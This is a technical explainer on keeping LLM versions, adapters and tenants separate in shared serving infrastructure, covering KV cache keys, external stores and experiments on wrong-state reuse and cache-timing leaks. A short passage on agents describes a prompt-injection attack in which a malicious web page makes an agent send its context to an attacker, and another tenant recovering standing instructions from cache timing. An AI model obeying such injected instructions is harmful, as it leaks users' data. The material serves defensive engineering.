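# Keeping AI model versions separate when they share inference hardware, caches and adapters

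## How a served model stores and reuses its work

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Providers run these models on accelerators, which are chips, mostly GPUs, that multiply large matrices quickly. The chips are expensive, so providers run many requests on each one at once and may run several versions of a model on the same cluster. For the same reason, the serving software keeps intermediate results from one request in case a later one can use them.

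Sharing hardware, caches and adapters makes it hard to keep model versions separate. A model version is one exact set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training), including any adapter and numerical precision, behind a name that users call. The weights stay fixed while the model serves requests, but the system builds up runtime state, the data it creates while answering them. Contamination occurs when state that belongs to another version, adapter or tenant affects a request in any way. A tenant is a customer or user group whose data must stay separate from everyone else's.

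### One request from arrival to answer

Suppose a customer sends a prompt of 1,000 tokens, made up of 600 tokens of instructions that the customer's application sends with every request and a 400-token question. The provider's front end converts the text to tokens, and a load balancer picks a worker, which is one running copy of the serving engine with one set of weights loaded. A serving engine is software that runs a model for many requests at once, and vLLM and SGLang are two widely used examples. According to Gordic's *Inside vLLM*, which describes that engine's code as of August 2025, the balancer picks the worker with the lowest load score, in which a waiting request counts four times as much as a running one. The request then joins a queue, and a scheduler decides at every step which requests to advance.

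The model's main operation on the tokens is attention. In each layer, the model multiplies the vector x that represents a token by three weight matrices, which gives a query q = W_q x, a key k = W_k x and a value v = W_v x. To process token i, it compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens up to and including i, and averages their values accordingly. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, write this as

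a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_t≤i exp(q_i · k_t / √d),  o_i = Σ_j≤i a_ij v_j

where d is the length of the vectors, a_ij the weight that token i gives to token j, and o_i the output.

The model processes the prompt in the prefill phase. All 1,000 tokens are known in advance, so the accelerator can process them in parallel, and its arithmetic speed usually limits how fast prefill runs. Prefill ends with the first token of the answer. The decode phase then produces the remaining tokens one by one, because each depends on the one before. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change during decode, so the engine keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them at every step.

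Decode uses a chip poorly when it handles only one request at a time. For each new token, the accelerator reads all the weights from memory but does very little arithmetic with them. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) estimates that decode performs about one operation per byte on an NVIDIA H100, which could do about 295 in the time it takes to read that byte. The usual remedy is batching, in which the engine advances many requests in one step using a single read of the weights.

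In continuous batching, finished requests leave the batch after each step and new ones enter. vLLM joins the sequences end to end, and position indices and attention masks restrict each request to its own tokens. Requests from different customers in the same batch stay separate only if those indices and masks are correct.

### How much memory the cached state takes

For a standard transformer, the cached state of one token occupies

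bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

Each layer stores keys and values in parallel sets called KV heads, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value vector. Singh lists 32 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128 for Llama-3-8B, a small open model. With 2-byte numbers, a model of this size needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, for each token, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A 1,000-token prompt therefore takes about 131 MB before the model generates any output. The 70-billion-parameter model of the same family needs 327,680 bytes per token, so a single sequence of 128,000 tokens takes 42 GB, over half the memory of an 80 GB accelerator.

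The formula can give wrong results for newer designs. DeepSeek-V2 stores a compressed vector in each layer instead of full keys and values, for a total of 69,120 bytes per token. Other models mix attention layers with recurrent layers, whose state stays the same size as the text grows. Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers, but only 16 use full attention, and *Minima-KV* (2026) reports that its attention cache takes 65,536 bytes per token. Counting all 64 layers would give four times that figure. It would also miss the recurrent state, which is allocated separately for each sequence and has to be kept apart just as carefully by the operator.

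Early serving systems wasted much of this memory. They reserved one contiguous stretch per request, long enough for the longest answer it might produce, and Kwon and colleagues measured that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the space held the state of actual tokens. Their solution, PagedAttention, is based on how operating systems manage memory. It divides the cache into fixed-size blocks, or pages, that can be stored anywhere in memory, and a table records which blocks belong to which request. vLLM's default block holds 16 tokens, so the 1,000-token prompt fills 62 blocks and half of a 63rd. Each block takes up 2 MiB across all layers of the example model.

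### Reuse within a worker and across workers

Once the cache is divided into blocks, two requests can share a block. Prefix caching does this when a new request begins with the same tokens as an earlier one. If a second user of the same application sends the same 600 tokens of instructions with a different question, the worker finds 37 full blocks in the cache, which cover 592 tokens, and reads only the remaining 408 tokens of the prompt. These include the last 8 tokens of the instructions because, as vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* notes, the engine caches only full blocks. It looks up each block by a cache key, an identifier it derives from the block's tokens, all the tokens before them, and a few other values.

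A token's cached keys and values depend on every token before it, so the same word has different keys and values in two different sentences. For this kind of reuse, matching text in the middle of two prompts is therefore not enough, because the earlier tokens must match too.

Cached state also outlives the request that produced it. When a request ends, vLLM returns its blocks to a queue of free blocks but leaves their contents and cache keys in place. A later request can reuse them until vLLM needs the space and overwrites them.

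An external KV store extends this reuse from a single worker to the whole fleet, because any worker can load cached tensors from it. A worker checks its own cache first. On a miss, software called a connector derives a second key and queries the store. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, point out that such a store outlives the workers, so state written before a restart or an update is still there afterwards. They also stress that the connector's key, not the worker's, determines which requests count as equivalent across the fleet. Much of the difficulty in later sections comes from having two separate keys.

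*Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* (Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov) describes how Cloudflare, which hosts open models for other companies, runs prefill and decode on separate servers, so even a single request's cached state moves between machines. Clients can send a session label that routes a conversation back to where its state is stored. When Cloudflare's heaviest internal users adopted the label, the share of input tokens that came from cache rose from 60% to 80% at peak times. Within a cluster, an external store (Mooncake, together with LMCache or SGLang's HiCache) lets any prefill server reuse what another has computed. A provider that turns off such reuse loses a good deal of capacity, so sharing nothing is seldom a complete solution.

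### Why cached state belongs to the weights that made it

vLLM's documentation says that prefix caching "won't change model outputs". That holds under conditions, which Kfir and Kfir (2026), in *KV-LTM*, spell out for a proposed assistant memory made of stored KV caches. Restoring a cache and appending new text is mathematically the same as reading everything afresh if the complete prefix, the weights, the position numbering, the attention masks and the stored state itself are all the same. Even then real hardware may round differently from run to run, so a practical comparison needs a tolerance. In their design any change of model invalidates the stored state, and the system goes back to the original text.

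The condition on weights follows from the formula for a key, k = W_k x. A different matrix gives a different key for the same token. Adapters are the easiest place to see this, because they change a model by a small and explicit amount. The usual kind is LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap way to specialise a large model. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

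W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, with r much smaller than either d or k. Training changes only A and B. (In practice a constant also scales the product; here it is 1.)

In a small example, W is the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and BA = [[0,1],[0,0]], so the adapter adds the second number of the input to the first. For a token with input (1,2), the key is (1,2) without the adapter and (3,2) with it. A later token with query (1,0) scores 1 against the first key and 3 against the second. After the division by √2 and the exponential in the attention formula, the earlier token's weight before normalisation is about four times as large with the adapter as without it.

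Suppose a worker running the adapter loads the key that the base model computed. It gets a score of 1 instead of the 3 its own weights would give. Both keys are pairs of numbers in the expected format, so the mismatch raises no error and the worker continues.

An adapter can change the cached keys even if it leaves the key matrices alone. Each layer takes its input from the layer below, so a change to the values or queries in one layer alters the keys in every layer above it. Retraining a checkpoint or rounding its weights to 8 bits also changes the keys. Even when the weights are identical, a worker set up for one cache number format may misread state stored in another or fail to load it. Song and colleagues use the word "provenance" for the information that must accompany cached state: the weights, adapter and number format that produced it, and the group allowed to share it.

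### Why several versions run at once

This matters mainly because providers run more than one version at a time, if only during updates. Replacing every worker at once would interrupt the service, so operators use a rolling update, which replaces workers in steps while old and new ones both take traffic, often under one public name and with a shared external store. Before an update, a provider may also test a candidate version on a small part of the traffic for as long as it needs to compare the results.

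Adapters lead to many versions of a model because each one takes little storage. With GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each customised version from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred customised versions then need about 354 GB, including the shared base, instead of the 35 TB that full copies would take. A provider can therefore offer each customer a separate adapter, but the resulting versions should not share cached state, even though they share nearly all their weights.

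Precision can also vary within a fleet. Some workers may run with 16-bit weights and others with 8-bit or smaller weights, which save memory and computation, and users may see all of them as one model.

### Wrong answers, disclosure and delay

The harm most specific to running versions side by side is that a request can use state from the wrong one. Song and colleagues trained two adapters to label reviews by opposite rules, then had the workers serving them share an external store whose key left out the adapter. On 100 short reviews, one adapter's accuracy fell from 94% to 64% when it received the other's cached state; 32 answers went from right to wrong and 2 went from wrong to right. Opposite rules are close to a worst case. When the same team mixed 16-bit and 8-bit copies of one model, 34 of 40 outputs changed, but they found no significant loss of accuracy in the tasks they graded. The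 damage from using the wrong state seems to depend on whether the two versions disagree about the text in the shared prefix.

Sharing cached state can leak information about earlier prompts even when the state is valid for the request that loads it. A prompt whose opening is already in the cache gets its first token sooner, so anyone who measures that delay can learn that somebody sent the same text before. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, an observer on a different worker timed a list of 100 candidate prompts and picked out the victim's with 93% accuracy. The victim had used a salt, a value added to the cache key so that only requests with the same value can share state. The worker's own cache kept requests with different salts separate, but the external store did not. The attack can only identify prompts that are on the candidate list, and it stopped working when the store was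 under saturating load.

Deployments can also slow one another even when no state passes between them. Gordic describes a very long prompt taking up a whole engine step while other requests wait, a problem engines reduce by splitting long prefills into chunks. Separating versions can also cause delays, because each version keeps its own copy of a common prefix and the copies compete for cache space. When the copies outgrew a fixed cache budget in Song and colleagues' tests on vLLM, the time to first token rose from 0.024 to 0.065 seconds and throughput fell from 42 to 15 requests per second. An operator who separates versions has to provide memory for every copy or accept that a busy version will push the others' prefixes out of the cache.

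## Listing what deployments share and choosing how far to separate them

A deployment here means one model version and the tenants it serves. Two deployments can contaminate or slow each other only through something they both use, so the first step in separating them is to list what they share.

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a security review of 120 studies of models sold as cloud services, divides such a service into five layers: model supply (weights and adapters), the inference runtime, the interface that checks callers and bills them, the assembly of the prompt by the customer's application, and whatever happens to the output. It also draws five boundaries between parties that have no reason to trust each other, including one between tenants inside the runtime. Most contamination happens in the runtime, so an inventory has to divide that layer further. The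 inventory also has to cover contamination between two versions that serve the same customer, which a boundary between tenants misses.

### Four questions for each shared layer

To list what deployments share, an operator traces one request per deployment from the gateway to the answer and records every process, store and device it touches. Configuration files and running processes are better evidence than the architecture diagram, because some shared parts are easy to overlook. At Cloudflare, for example, Chen and colleagues extended the cluster's cache from GPU memory to NVMe drives, which keeps sessions reusable for longer. An inventory there has to include those drives, as well as the small draft model that proposes tokens for a larger model to check.

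Wherever two deployments use the same thing, the operator asks:

1. Can deployment B read A's state?
2. Can A's state alter B's output?
3. Can A's state displace B's?
4. Can B infer A's state from timing?

The operator then swaps A and B and asks again, because a busy version can empty a quiet one's cache while the quiet one hardly affects it. With 22 deployments there are 231 pairs, so the operator can save work by grouping deployments that have the same arrangement and examining one pair of each kind. The table lists typical answers.

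| Shared layer | How B could read A's state, or A's state alter B's output | How A could displace B's state, or B infer A's | Harm | Visible symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway and router | Wrong route, or a reply matched to the wrong request | Common queues and rate limits | Wrong version answers, or a reply reaches the wrong customer | Logged version differs from the worker's |
| Stored-response cache (whole answers kept for repeated prompts) | Key omits version or tenant | Eviction; almost instant reply on a hit | Outdated or private answers | Old answers return word for word after an update |
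| Worker prefix cache | Key omits the adapter | Eviction; earlier first token on a hit | Wrong answers; disclosure of prompts | Cache hits on a customer's first prompt |
| External KV store | Connector's key omits weights, adapter or number format | Eviction; earlier first token, even on another worker | Wrong answers across the fleet | Cache hits on a version that has only just started |
| Adapter slots (memory for loaded adapters) | Index points to another customer's adapter | One adapter evicts another; reloading takes time | Answers follow another customer's training | Wrong format or labels; slow first request after a pause |
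| Batch | Wrong index or mask; different rounding | Long prefills hold up other requests | Mixed-up text; delay | Output changes under load but not when run alone |
| Accelerator memory | Uncleared pages, or pages assigned twice | Less room for B's cache | Leftover data; interrupted requests | Garbled text; sudden pauses |
| Host memory | Copies finish in the wrong order | Eviction of weights or saved state | Corrupt answers; slow starts | Errors only after a model swap |

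One deployment can usually read or alter another's state only through a fault, such as an incomplete key or a wrong index, which an operator can look for and fix. Displacement and timing differences occur in normal operation wherever deployments share a layer, so the operator has to decide how much to accept. Batching can also change rounding. Zhou and colleagues count it among the causes of harmless numerical differences, so a changed word in the output doesn't prove that state has leaked.

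The gateway usually gets too little scrutiny. Cloudflare's load balancer rewrites the decode server's replies to add information from the prefill server, including the number of cached tokens. If customers share a cache, that number can reveal a cache hit without measuring response times.

### What several models on one accelerator share, and what it saves

Providers accept these risks because dedicated hardware is often idle. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model marketplace at Alibaba Cloud where 94.1% of 779 models received only 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. Several systems now put such models on the same GPUs, and they differ in what the models share.

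MuxServe (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) keeps several models in GPU memory at the same time. The models run in separate vLLM processes, but a memory manager gives all of them blocks from a single KV cache space. Each block holds the state of one attention head for a few tokens. Heads are often the same size in different models, so one model can reuse a block that another has freed. On synthetic traffic, MuxServe reached up to 1.8 times the throughput of earlier methods. On recorded real traffic, it reached at most 1.38 times the throughput of running each model on separate GPUs.

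The MuxServe tests also show how much displacement can reduce throughput. With three models on four GPUs, a first-come-first-served scheduler handled 3.8 requests per second. MuxServe's scheduler, which gives each model a quota of cache blocks and adjusts it to demand, handled 6.2.

GPU memory limits MuxServe to two or three typical models per GPU. Other systems keep idle models in host memory and load them on request, but if they switch only when a request ends, they need a GPU for every model that is busy at a given moment. Xiang and colleagues calculate the expected number of busy models as

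E[m] = M(1 − e^(−λT))

where M is the number of models, λ the request rate of each and T the time a request takes. For 100 models that each receive 0.037 requests per second, with 16.79 seconds per request, this gives about 46. Very light traffic thus still ties up nearly half as many GPUs as there are models.

Aegaeon avoids this by switching models partway through an answer. It copies the KV cache to host memory, loads another model's weights and returns to the first request later. It keeps the same serving engine and replaces only the weights and the KV cache. In a trial deployment at Alibaba Cloud, it served 47 models with 213 GPUs instead of 1,192. The paper's figure of seven models per GPU comes from a separate test and counts only the ten GPUs used for decoding. Including the six used for prefill lowers the figure to about 4.4.

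Switching this often makes the order of memory copies critical. A request must not start decoding before its cached state has arrived, and a new copy must not overwrite memory that an earlier copy is still using. Xiang and colleagues warn that breaking either rule can corrupt the results, so Aegaeon tracks each transfer separately. It also pools cache memory by tensor shape, not by model. Two versions of the same model normally have cache tensors of the same shape, so their blocks can sit next to each other in one pool, and only the engine's records show which version each block belongs to.

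*Prism* (Yu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating them. Its memory layer, kvcached, gives each engine a large range of addresses but attaches physical memory only when needed, in 2 MB pages. Memory that one model releases can then hold another's weights or cache. kvcached puts different models' blocks on different pages, although the reason given in the paper is to avoid size conflicts, not to protect data. Models on a GPU still share a request queue and a pool of engines started in advance.

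Prism served 58 models on 16 GPUs and met its latency targets for nearly 99% of first tokens. An extended version of MuxServe needed 32 GPUs to do the same. Two unnamed companies compared clusters with and without Prism on copies of the same live traffic. With Prism, one processed 3.89 times as many tokens per GPU, and the other earned 2.86 times as much revenue per GPU.

All of these savings were reported by the systems' own developers, and they depend on models being idle much of the time. Yu and colleagues found that models in one provider's traffic were idle over 70% of the time on average. When they gave two models a constant heavy load, Prism had nothing to redistribute and made each output token about 13% slower than fixed partitions did. Two versions that are both busy during an update are closer to this constant-load case. The evaluations also mostly measure speed and throughput,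 so they are weak evidence that state stays with the model that produced it.

### Degrees of separation, from cheapest to dearest

**Separate keys** leave deployments on the same worker or store but make them look up cached state under different identifiers. This prevents reuse of the wrong state if the key contains everything that distinguishes the deployments. The deployments still compete for memory and computing time, and duplicating prefixes can reduce throughput. Zhou and colleagues cite a system that shares only the cache entries it classifies as harmless and achieves up to 2.66 times the throughput of a separate cache for every user.

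**Separate processes** give each deployment its own engine, with its own queue, prefix cache and adapter slots. Each process normally also needs its own copy of the weights, which is about 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Separate processes can still share memory, as they do in MuxServe, where they use a common cache space.

**Hardware partitions** divide one accelerator. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU splits memory and computing units into independent instances, while its Multi-Process Service splits only the computing units between processes. With fixed partitions, a busy deployment can't use an idle one's memory. On one traffic record, Prism handled up to 3.5 times as many requests as fixed partitions within the same latency target.

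**Separate accelerators** end the competition for GPU memory and computing time, but rarely used models leave most of their hardware idle. Deployments may still share the host's memory, the external store and the gateway.

**Separate clusters** also have their own hosts and stores, so they may share only the gateway and management software. Each cluster needs its own spare capacity for peaks and failures, and none can reuse a prefix that another has computed.

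A degree of separation that requires more resources doesn't automatically include the less demanding ones. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, the workers were separate, but the wrong state still reached them through the external store. Two deployments that share a GPU and have complete cache keys can be better protected against wrong answers than two on different GPUs with incomplete keys.

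### A choice for two versions and twenty adapters

Suppose a provider runs an 8-billion-parameter model on 80 GB accelerators, and its current version keeps ten of them busy at peak. A new version will receive 5% of the traffic. Twenty customers have their own adapters for the current version, each with as little traffic as the marketplace models above. Running each version and adapter on separate accelerators would require 31: ten for the current version, one for the new version and one for each adapter.

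The new version needs its own worker anyway because it has different weights. Its 5% of the traffic needs about half an accelerator, so giving it a whole one wastes little capacity. This also separates the deployment whose behaviour the provider knows least about. If the deployment fails, the router can send its traffic back to the current version.

The external store is a harder decision. The provider could let the new version use it under a separate key, or disconnect the new version until that key has been tested. Suppose that 60% of input tokens normally come from cache, so workers compute the other 40%. If the new version took 5% of traffic and reused nothing, the computed share would rise to 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 100% = 43%, which is 7.5% more prefill work. That is reasonable for a short trial. At half the traffic, the computed share would be 70%, or 75% more work, so the provider needs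 a reliable key before sending the new version much more traffic. Disconnecting the store also delays the new version's first tokens, which makes it unfair to compare the two versions' speed.

Sharing is the better choice for the adapters. At 0.037 requests per second each and 16.79 seconds per request, the twenty adapters together have about 12 requests in progress on average, which one worker can batch. The provider could put them all on two accelerators, the second in case the first fails, and keep them off the main service's workers so that neither group's requests can evict the other's cached prefixes. This would bring the total to 13 accelerators instead of 31.

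Within that pool, every customer needs separate keys, and whether the cached copies fit depends on the length of the prompts. After 16 GB of weights, perhaps 2 GB of adapters and 6 GB of working space, each accelerator has 56 GB left for cached state, enough for about 427,000 tokens at 128 KiB per token. If each customer's prompts begin with 600 tokens of instructions, twenty copies take up only 1.6 GB. If they begin with 20,000 tokens of tool descriptions and documents, the copies take up 52 GB and leave almost no room for the conversations. The provider would then have to add accelerators or accept frequent recomputation.

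These customers still share the batch, the adapter slots and the accelerator's memory. A customer whose contract forbids this sharing needs its own accelerator and separate keys in any store it uses.

### Who can put each separation in place

A customer can do little of this alone. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues assessed, customers can deploy 20 without the provider's help, all on top of an unmodified interface. The other 30, including both that isolate cached state in the runtime, need the provider. On a public interface, a customer can therefore ask which layers are shared and what separates them, but can't change either. The customer has more say with a dedicated deployment in an environment it controls or audits. A customer who goes through a reseller also can't easily verify which model is answering.

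Confidential computing uses hardware to shield a running program from the machine's operator, but tenants inside the same protected engine can still share a cache, so it doesn't fill this gap. It slows most model queries on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs by less than 7%. None of the 120 studies tested whether such an engine keeps one tenant's prompts private from another when it uses prefix sharing.

For agents, which are applications that let a model's output trigger actions such as reading files or calling web services, the customer usually controls the files, credentials and network connections instead. These need a separate inventory. Zhou and colleagues describe one application attacked in two ways. Instructions on a malicious web page make the agent send its context to the attacker's server, and, separately, another tenant recovers the application's standing instructions from cache timing. Blocking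 the agent's outgoing connections would stop only the first attack, and a private cache would stop only the second.

Customers can also build protection for agents on top of a commercial interface. In CaMeL, one of the surveyed designs, a model plans the actions from the user's request alone, and a second model that can't choose tools reads the untrusted material. This design limits what an agent does with a web page, but its model calls still go to the provider's runtime, where another version's cached state can affect them.

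## Cache keys that separate versions, adapters and tenants

Separate keys keep deployments apart with the least overhead, and any two deployments that share a worker or a store depend on them. The worker's cache and the external store each derive their own key, and the store's key often leaves out values that the worker's key includes.

### How a worker's own cache separates requests

vLLM computes a hash for every full block of tokens. A hash function turns an input of any length into a number of fixed length, so the engine can find a block by comparing numbers instead of whole prompts. For block i the hash is

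h_i = H(h_i−1, t_i, e_i)

where h_i−1 is the hash of the preceding block (the parent), t_i the tokens in the block and e_i any extra values. The parent's hash depends on its own parent in the same way, so h_i covers the whole prompt up to the end of block i. The extra values include the adapter's ID, a hash of any image in the prompt, and the salt. Images need a hash because the engine replaces every image with the same placeholder tokens.

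vLLM adds the salt to the first block only. This is enough, because a different h_1 leads to a different h_2 and so on down the chain. Two customers who send the same 600 tokens of instructions with different salts share none of the 37 full blocks. The salt is optional, and requests without one can all share with each other.

SGLang stores cached prefixes in a tree, where two prompts share cached state along the path from the root until their tokens differ. *SGLang RadixCache & Memory Management*, a walkthrough of the code, describes a key that combines the list of tokens with an optional extra string, which can hold an adapter's ID or a salt. Entries with different strings never share a node, even if all their tokens match.

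Neither key needs to identify the base weights, because a worker normally loads one set of weights, and its cache exists only inside that worker. The adapter and the salt can change between requests, so the key must include them.

The choice of salt determines which users can share cached prompts. NVIDIA's *KV Cache System*, which documents a similar option in the TensorRT-LLM engine, suggests a user ID or a tenant ID. Giving each company one salt lets colleagues safely share a long company prompt, which a separate salt for each user would prevent. vLLM reads the salt from the request, so a customer with direct access to the engine could share another customer's cache by guessing its salt. It is safer for the provider's gateway to set a hard-to-guess salt and overwrite any salt the customer sends.

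### How an external store derives a second key

Providers add an external store to keep more state than the workers can hold. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) report in *LMCache* that the cached state their users store has grown far beyond GPU memory capacity. LMCache's current documentation describes a separate server process on each machine, which several vLLM instances can share.

The connector between the engine and the store derives the store's key. In an earlier version of the LMCache source code, this key has five parts: a format label, the model's name, the number of parallel workers, the worker's ID, and a hash of a token chunk. It has no field for an adapter or a salt.

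Suppose a provider serves the 8-billion-parameter model with adapters A and B on separate workers, and both versions receive the same 384-token prompt. The connector divides the prompt into three chunks of 128 tokens, T1, T2 and T3. If it uses only the tokens and the model's name, the keys are

k_1 = H(name, T1)
k_2 = H(name, T1, T2)
k_3 = H(name, T1, T2, T3)

and they are the same for A and B. To add provenance, the connector computes a digest P (a short hash) of the weights, adapter, number format and sharing group, and includes it in each key, for example k_1 = H(P, name, T1). A and B have different digests, so all three keys differ. At 128 KiB per token, each chunk takes up 16 MiB.

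| Event | Keys from tokens and model name | Keys with provenance |
|---|---|---|
| A receives the prompt first | Three misses; A computes and stores three chunks | The same |
| B receives the prompt | Three hits; B loads A's state for 384 tokens | Three misses; B computes and stores its own chunks |
| Another worker running B receives it | Three hits, again on A's state | Three hits on B's state |
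| Space used in the store | 48 MiB | 96 MiB |

With the incomplete key, both versions load the state from whichever wrote first. XCENA's *Maru KV Cache Management* describes a store that silently ignores a second write under an existing key until the caller deletes the first entry, so B could not correct the entry even if it computed the right state.

The fault also requires a prompt long enough to fill a chunk. A 100-token prompt is too short, so the connector stores nothing and the versions can't collide. An operator who tests a new store only with short prompts could wrongly conclude that it keeps the versions separate.

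### What three connectors leave out

Song and colleagues read the source code of three vLLM connectors: LMCache's connector, vLLM's own filesystem connector and vLLM's Mooncake integration. When a worker computes cached state, the engine has the tokens, the adapter, the salt, and the weights at their current precision and version. The connector receives only the token IDs, the model's name, the number of accelerators the model is split across, the worker's position among them, and the number format of the cache. All three connectors therefore leave the adapter, salt, weight version and weight precision out of their cache keys.

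Different developers wrote these connectors, which suggests that the omission comes from a common design rather than one programmer's mistake. A store that identifies state by its tokens can share it across the fleet without any information about the workers, but it can't separate requests by information it doesn't receive. According to one deployment guide that the audit cites, operators should change the store's namespace (a label that separates groups of entries) whenever they change weights, precision or adapters. LMCache's developers received a request to include the adapter in keys and closed it as "not planned".

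### What the wrong state does to answers

Song and colleagues tested running systems with pairs of workers. The first, the seeder, fills the store with state for a set of prompts. The second, the retriever, runs on another GPU with a different adapter, precision or format and receives the same prompts. A counter in the engine shows how many tokens the retriever loads from the store instead of computing.

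They switched the store off to get an isolated reference, then compared the retriever's answers with that reference and with the answers it gave when it loaded its own stored state. The second comparison separates the effect of loading the wrong state from any effect of using a store at all.

For tasks with known answers, they counted how many answers went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right. If the other version's state made no difference, the two counts would be about equal. For the opposite-rule adapters described earlier, 32 answers went from right to wrong and 2 went from wrong to right. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand trials.

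| Difference between seeder and retriever | Task | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the seeder's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters with opposite rules | 100 short reviews, vLLM | 94% | 64% |
| Adapters with opposite rules | 200 film reviews, vLLM | 94.5% | 71.5% |
| Weight precision | 200 reviews, 7-billion-parameter model | 97% | 97% |
| Number format of the cache | Reviews, SGLang | 94.5% to 97.5% | About 47% |
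| Number format of the cache | Reasoning questions, SGLang | 94% | 0% |

Adapters that don't contradict each other also interfered. With one adapter trained for English and one for French, all 30 test prompts loaded the wrong state and 25 of the outputs changed. This test had no answer key, so it doesn't show how many of the changes were harmful.

The results for weight precision are more reassuring. In 60 tasks where the model had to find facts in a memo, most outputs changed in wording but every answer stayed the same. On reasoning questions, no difference was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.125. Four right answers turning wrong, with none turning right, would give that p-value, so a loss of four percentage points on a 100-question test could fail to reach significance. An operator who needs identical outputs, or who serves a harder task than these, still has reason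 to keep the precisions separate.

A mismatch in number format does the most damage because the retriever misreads the stored bits. Both bfloat16 and float16 use 16 bits per number but split them differently between the exponent and the fraction. The bits that represent 0.5 in bfloat16 represent 1.75 in float16, and those for 100 represent about 3.39. On SGLang, reasoning accuracy fell to zero for every model size and family tested. vLLM's connectors include the number format in the key, so this failure didn't occur there. When one SGLang worker used an 8-bit cache format, the mismatched load never finished under the default setting. Under a more permissive setting, the engine rejected the entry and answered correctly.

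Song and colleagues also varied how much of the prompt's cached state came from the wrong adapter, keeping the reviews, the model and both adapters fixed. Accuracy was 92% with no state from the wrong adapter. It fell to 76% when the state for the first quarter of the prompt (33 tokens) came from the wrong adapter and the retriever computed the rest itself. It fell no further when the wrong state covered half, three quarters or all of the prompt. Since nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that the cached state caused the errors. It also means that loading only part of a prompt's state from the store offers little protection.

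The wrong state's position in the prompt may also matter. In a separate test, the team moved the words that express the reviewer's opinion into or out of the cached part and found a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.06). They conclude that position isn't the cause, but the result is too close to the significance threshold to settle the question.

### How often requests load the wrong state

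The share of requests that load the wrong state depends mostly on how often workers consult the store. Song and colleagues combined eight sets of standing instructions with real user questions and sent them to 16-bit and 8-bit copies of one model. When one copy filled the store before the other received any requests, 167 of 200 requests (83.5%) loaded the wrong state. When both copies ran together and kept their own caches warm, 3 of 200 (1.5%) did.

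The paper treats these figures as bounds on the rate in production, but the true rate could be below the lower one. On a test fleet of four workers, there was almost no wrong reuse when related requests were routed to the same worker. When requests were routed by load, the rate was 3% with 8 different prefixes, 8% with 32 and 16% with 128, because more prefixes overflowed the workers' own caches and sent requests to the store. Wrong reuse is therefore most common when workers rely most on the store. Workers that have just started, as many do during an update, have empty caches and depend on the store for every prefix.

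A missing salt leads to disclosure rather than wrong answers. In tests across seven model families, a worker with access to the store loaded a salted customer's state for a request with a different salt or none. This allowed the timing attack described earlier. The observer was 93% accurate with 100 candidate prompts and 100% accurate with ten or fewer.

Song and colleagues' paper is a preprint, and no other team has yet reported repeating the experiments. The tests ran workers on a single machine with a separate cache server, rather than across many machines. The vLLM tests used an older version, 0.9.2. The largest losses came from adapters trained to disagree. There is still direct evidence that incomplete keys deliver the wrong state, because the counter records each load and the effect disappears when the store is off. The accuracy figures and reuse rates come from constructed workloads,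 so they are much weaker evidence about any particular service.

### Two conditions for a safe key

Song and colleagues state what a key has to achieve as two conditions. Let x be the tokens, c the configuration of a request (its weights, adapter, formats and salt), KV(x, c) the state that a worker computes, and Key(x, c) the key in the store. For any two configurations c₁ and c₂:

KV(x, c₁) ≠ KV(x, c₂) ⇒ Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂)

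not ShareAllowed(c₁, c₂) ⇒ Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂)

The first condition prevents wrong answers by requiring different keys for adapters A and B, which produce different state from the same prompt. The second prevents disclosure by requiring different keys for two customers with different salts, even though their state is identical.

A key that included a fresh random number for each request would satisfy both conditions, but no request could ever reuse anything. Song and colleagues therefore also require every worker to describe the same configuration in the same way. Their key is

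Key(x, c) = f(x, H(enc(id₁, …, id_n)))

where id₁ to id_n identify the adapter, salt, weight precision, weight version and number format, enc joins them into one string, H hashes that string, and f is the connector's existing key function.

If enc writes each value's length before the value, different values can't produce the same string. Adapter "ab" with salt "c" becomes "2:ab1:c", while adapter "a" with salt "bc" becomes "1:a2:bc". Without the lengths, both would become "abc".

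No general procedure can decide whether two configurations will always produce the same state, so the operator has to list the properties that matter. The conditions protect only the listed properties. If someone changes an unlisted setting, such as how the model numbers token positions, the key stays the same even though the model produces a different state.

A store can also check an entry's provenance when reading it. QuillCache's *Identity-safe reuse* describes a small project that labels each block with its model, tokenizer, adapter and tenant, and refuses a request whose labels differ. In the project's own test, built to cause many collisions, matching by content alone served the wrong state in 12,000 of 12,400 hits, and the label check prevented all 12,000 errors. However, the system's reply also includes the number of refused blocks. A customer can infer from that number that another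 tenant has cached the same text, so an operator should record it only in internal logs.

### Identities that mean the same on every worker

Engines often number their adapters in the order they load them. Cache keys that contain these numbers work inside one process but not in a store that several processes use. Suppose worker 1 loads a legal adapter as number 1 and a medical adapter as number 2, and worker 2 loads them in the opposite order. The legal adapter's state then has a different key on each worker, so the two workers can't share it. The legal adapter on worker 1 also has the same number as the medical adapter on worker 2, so a request for one adapter can load the other's state.

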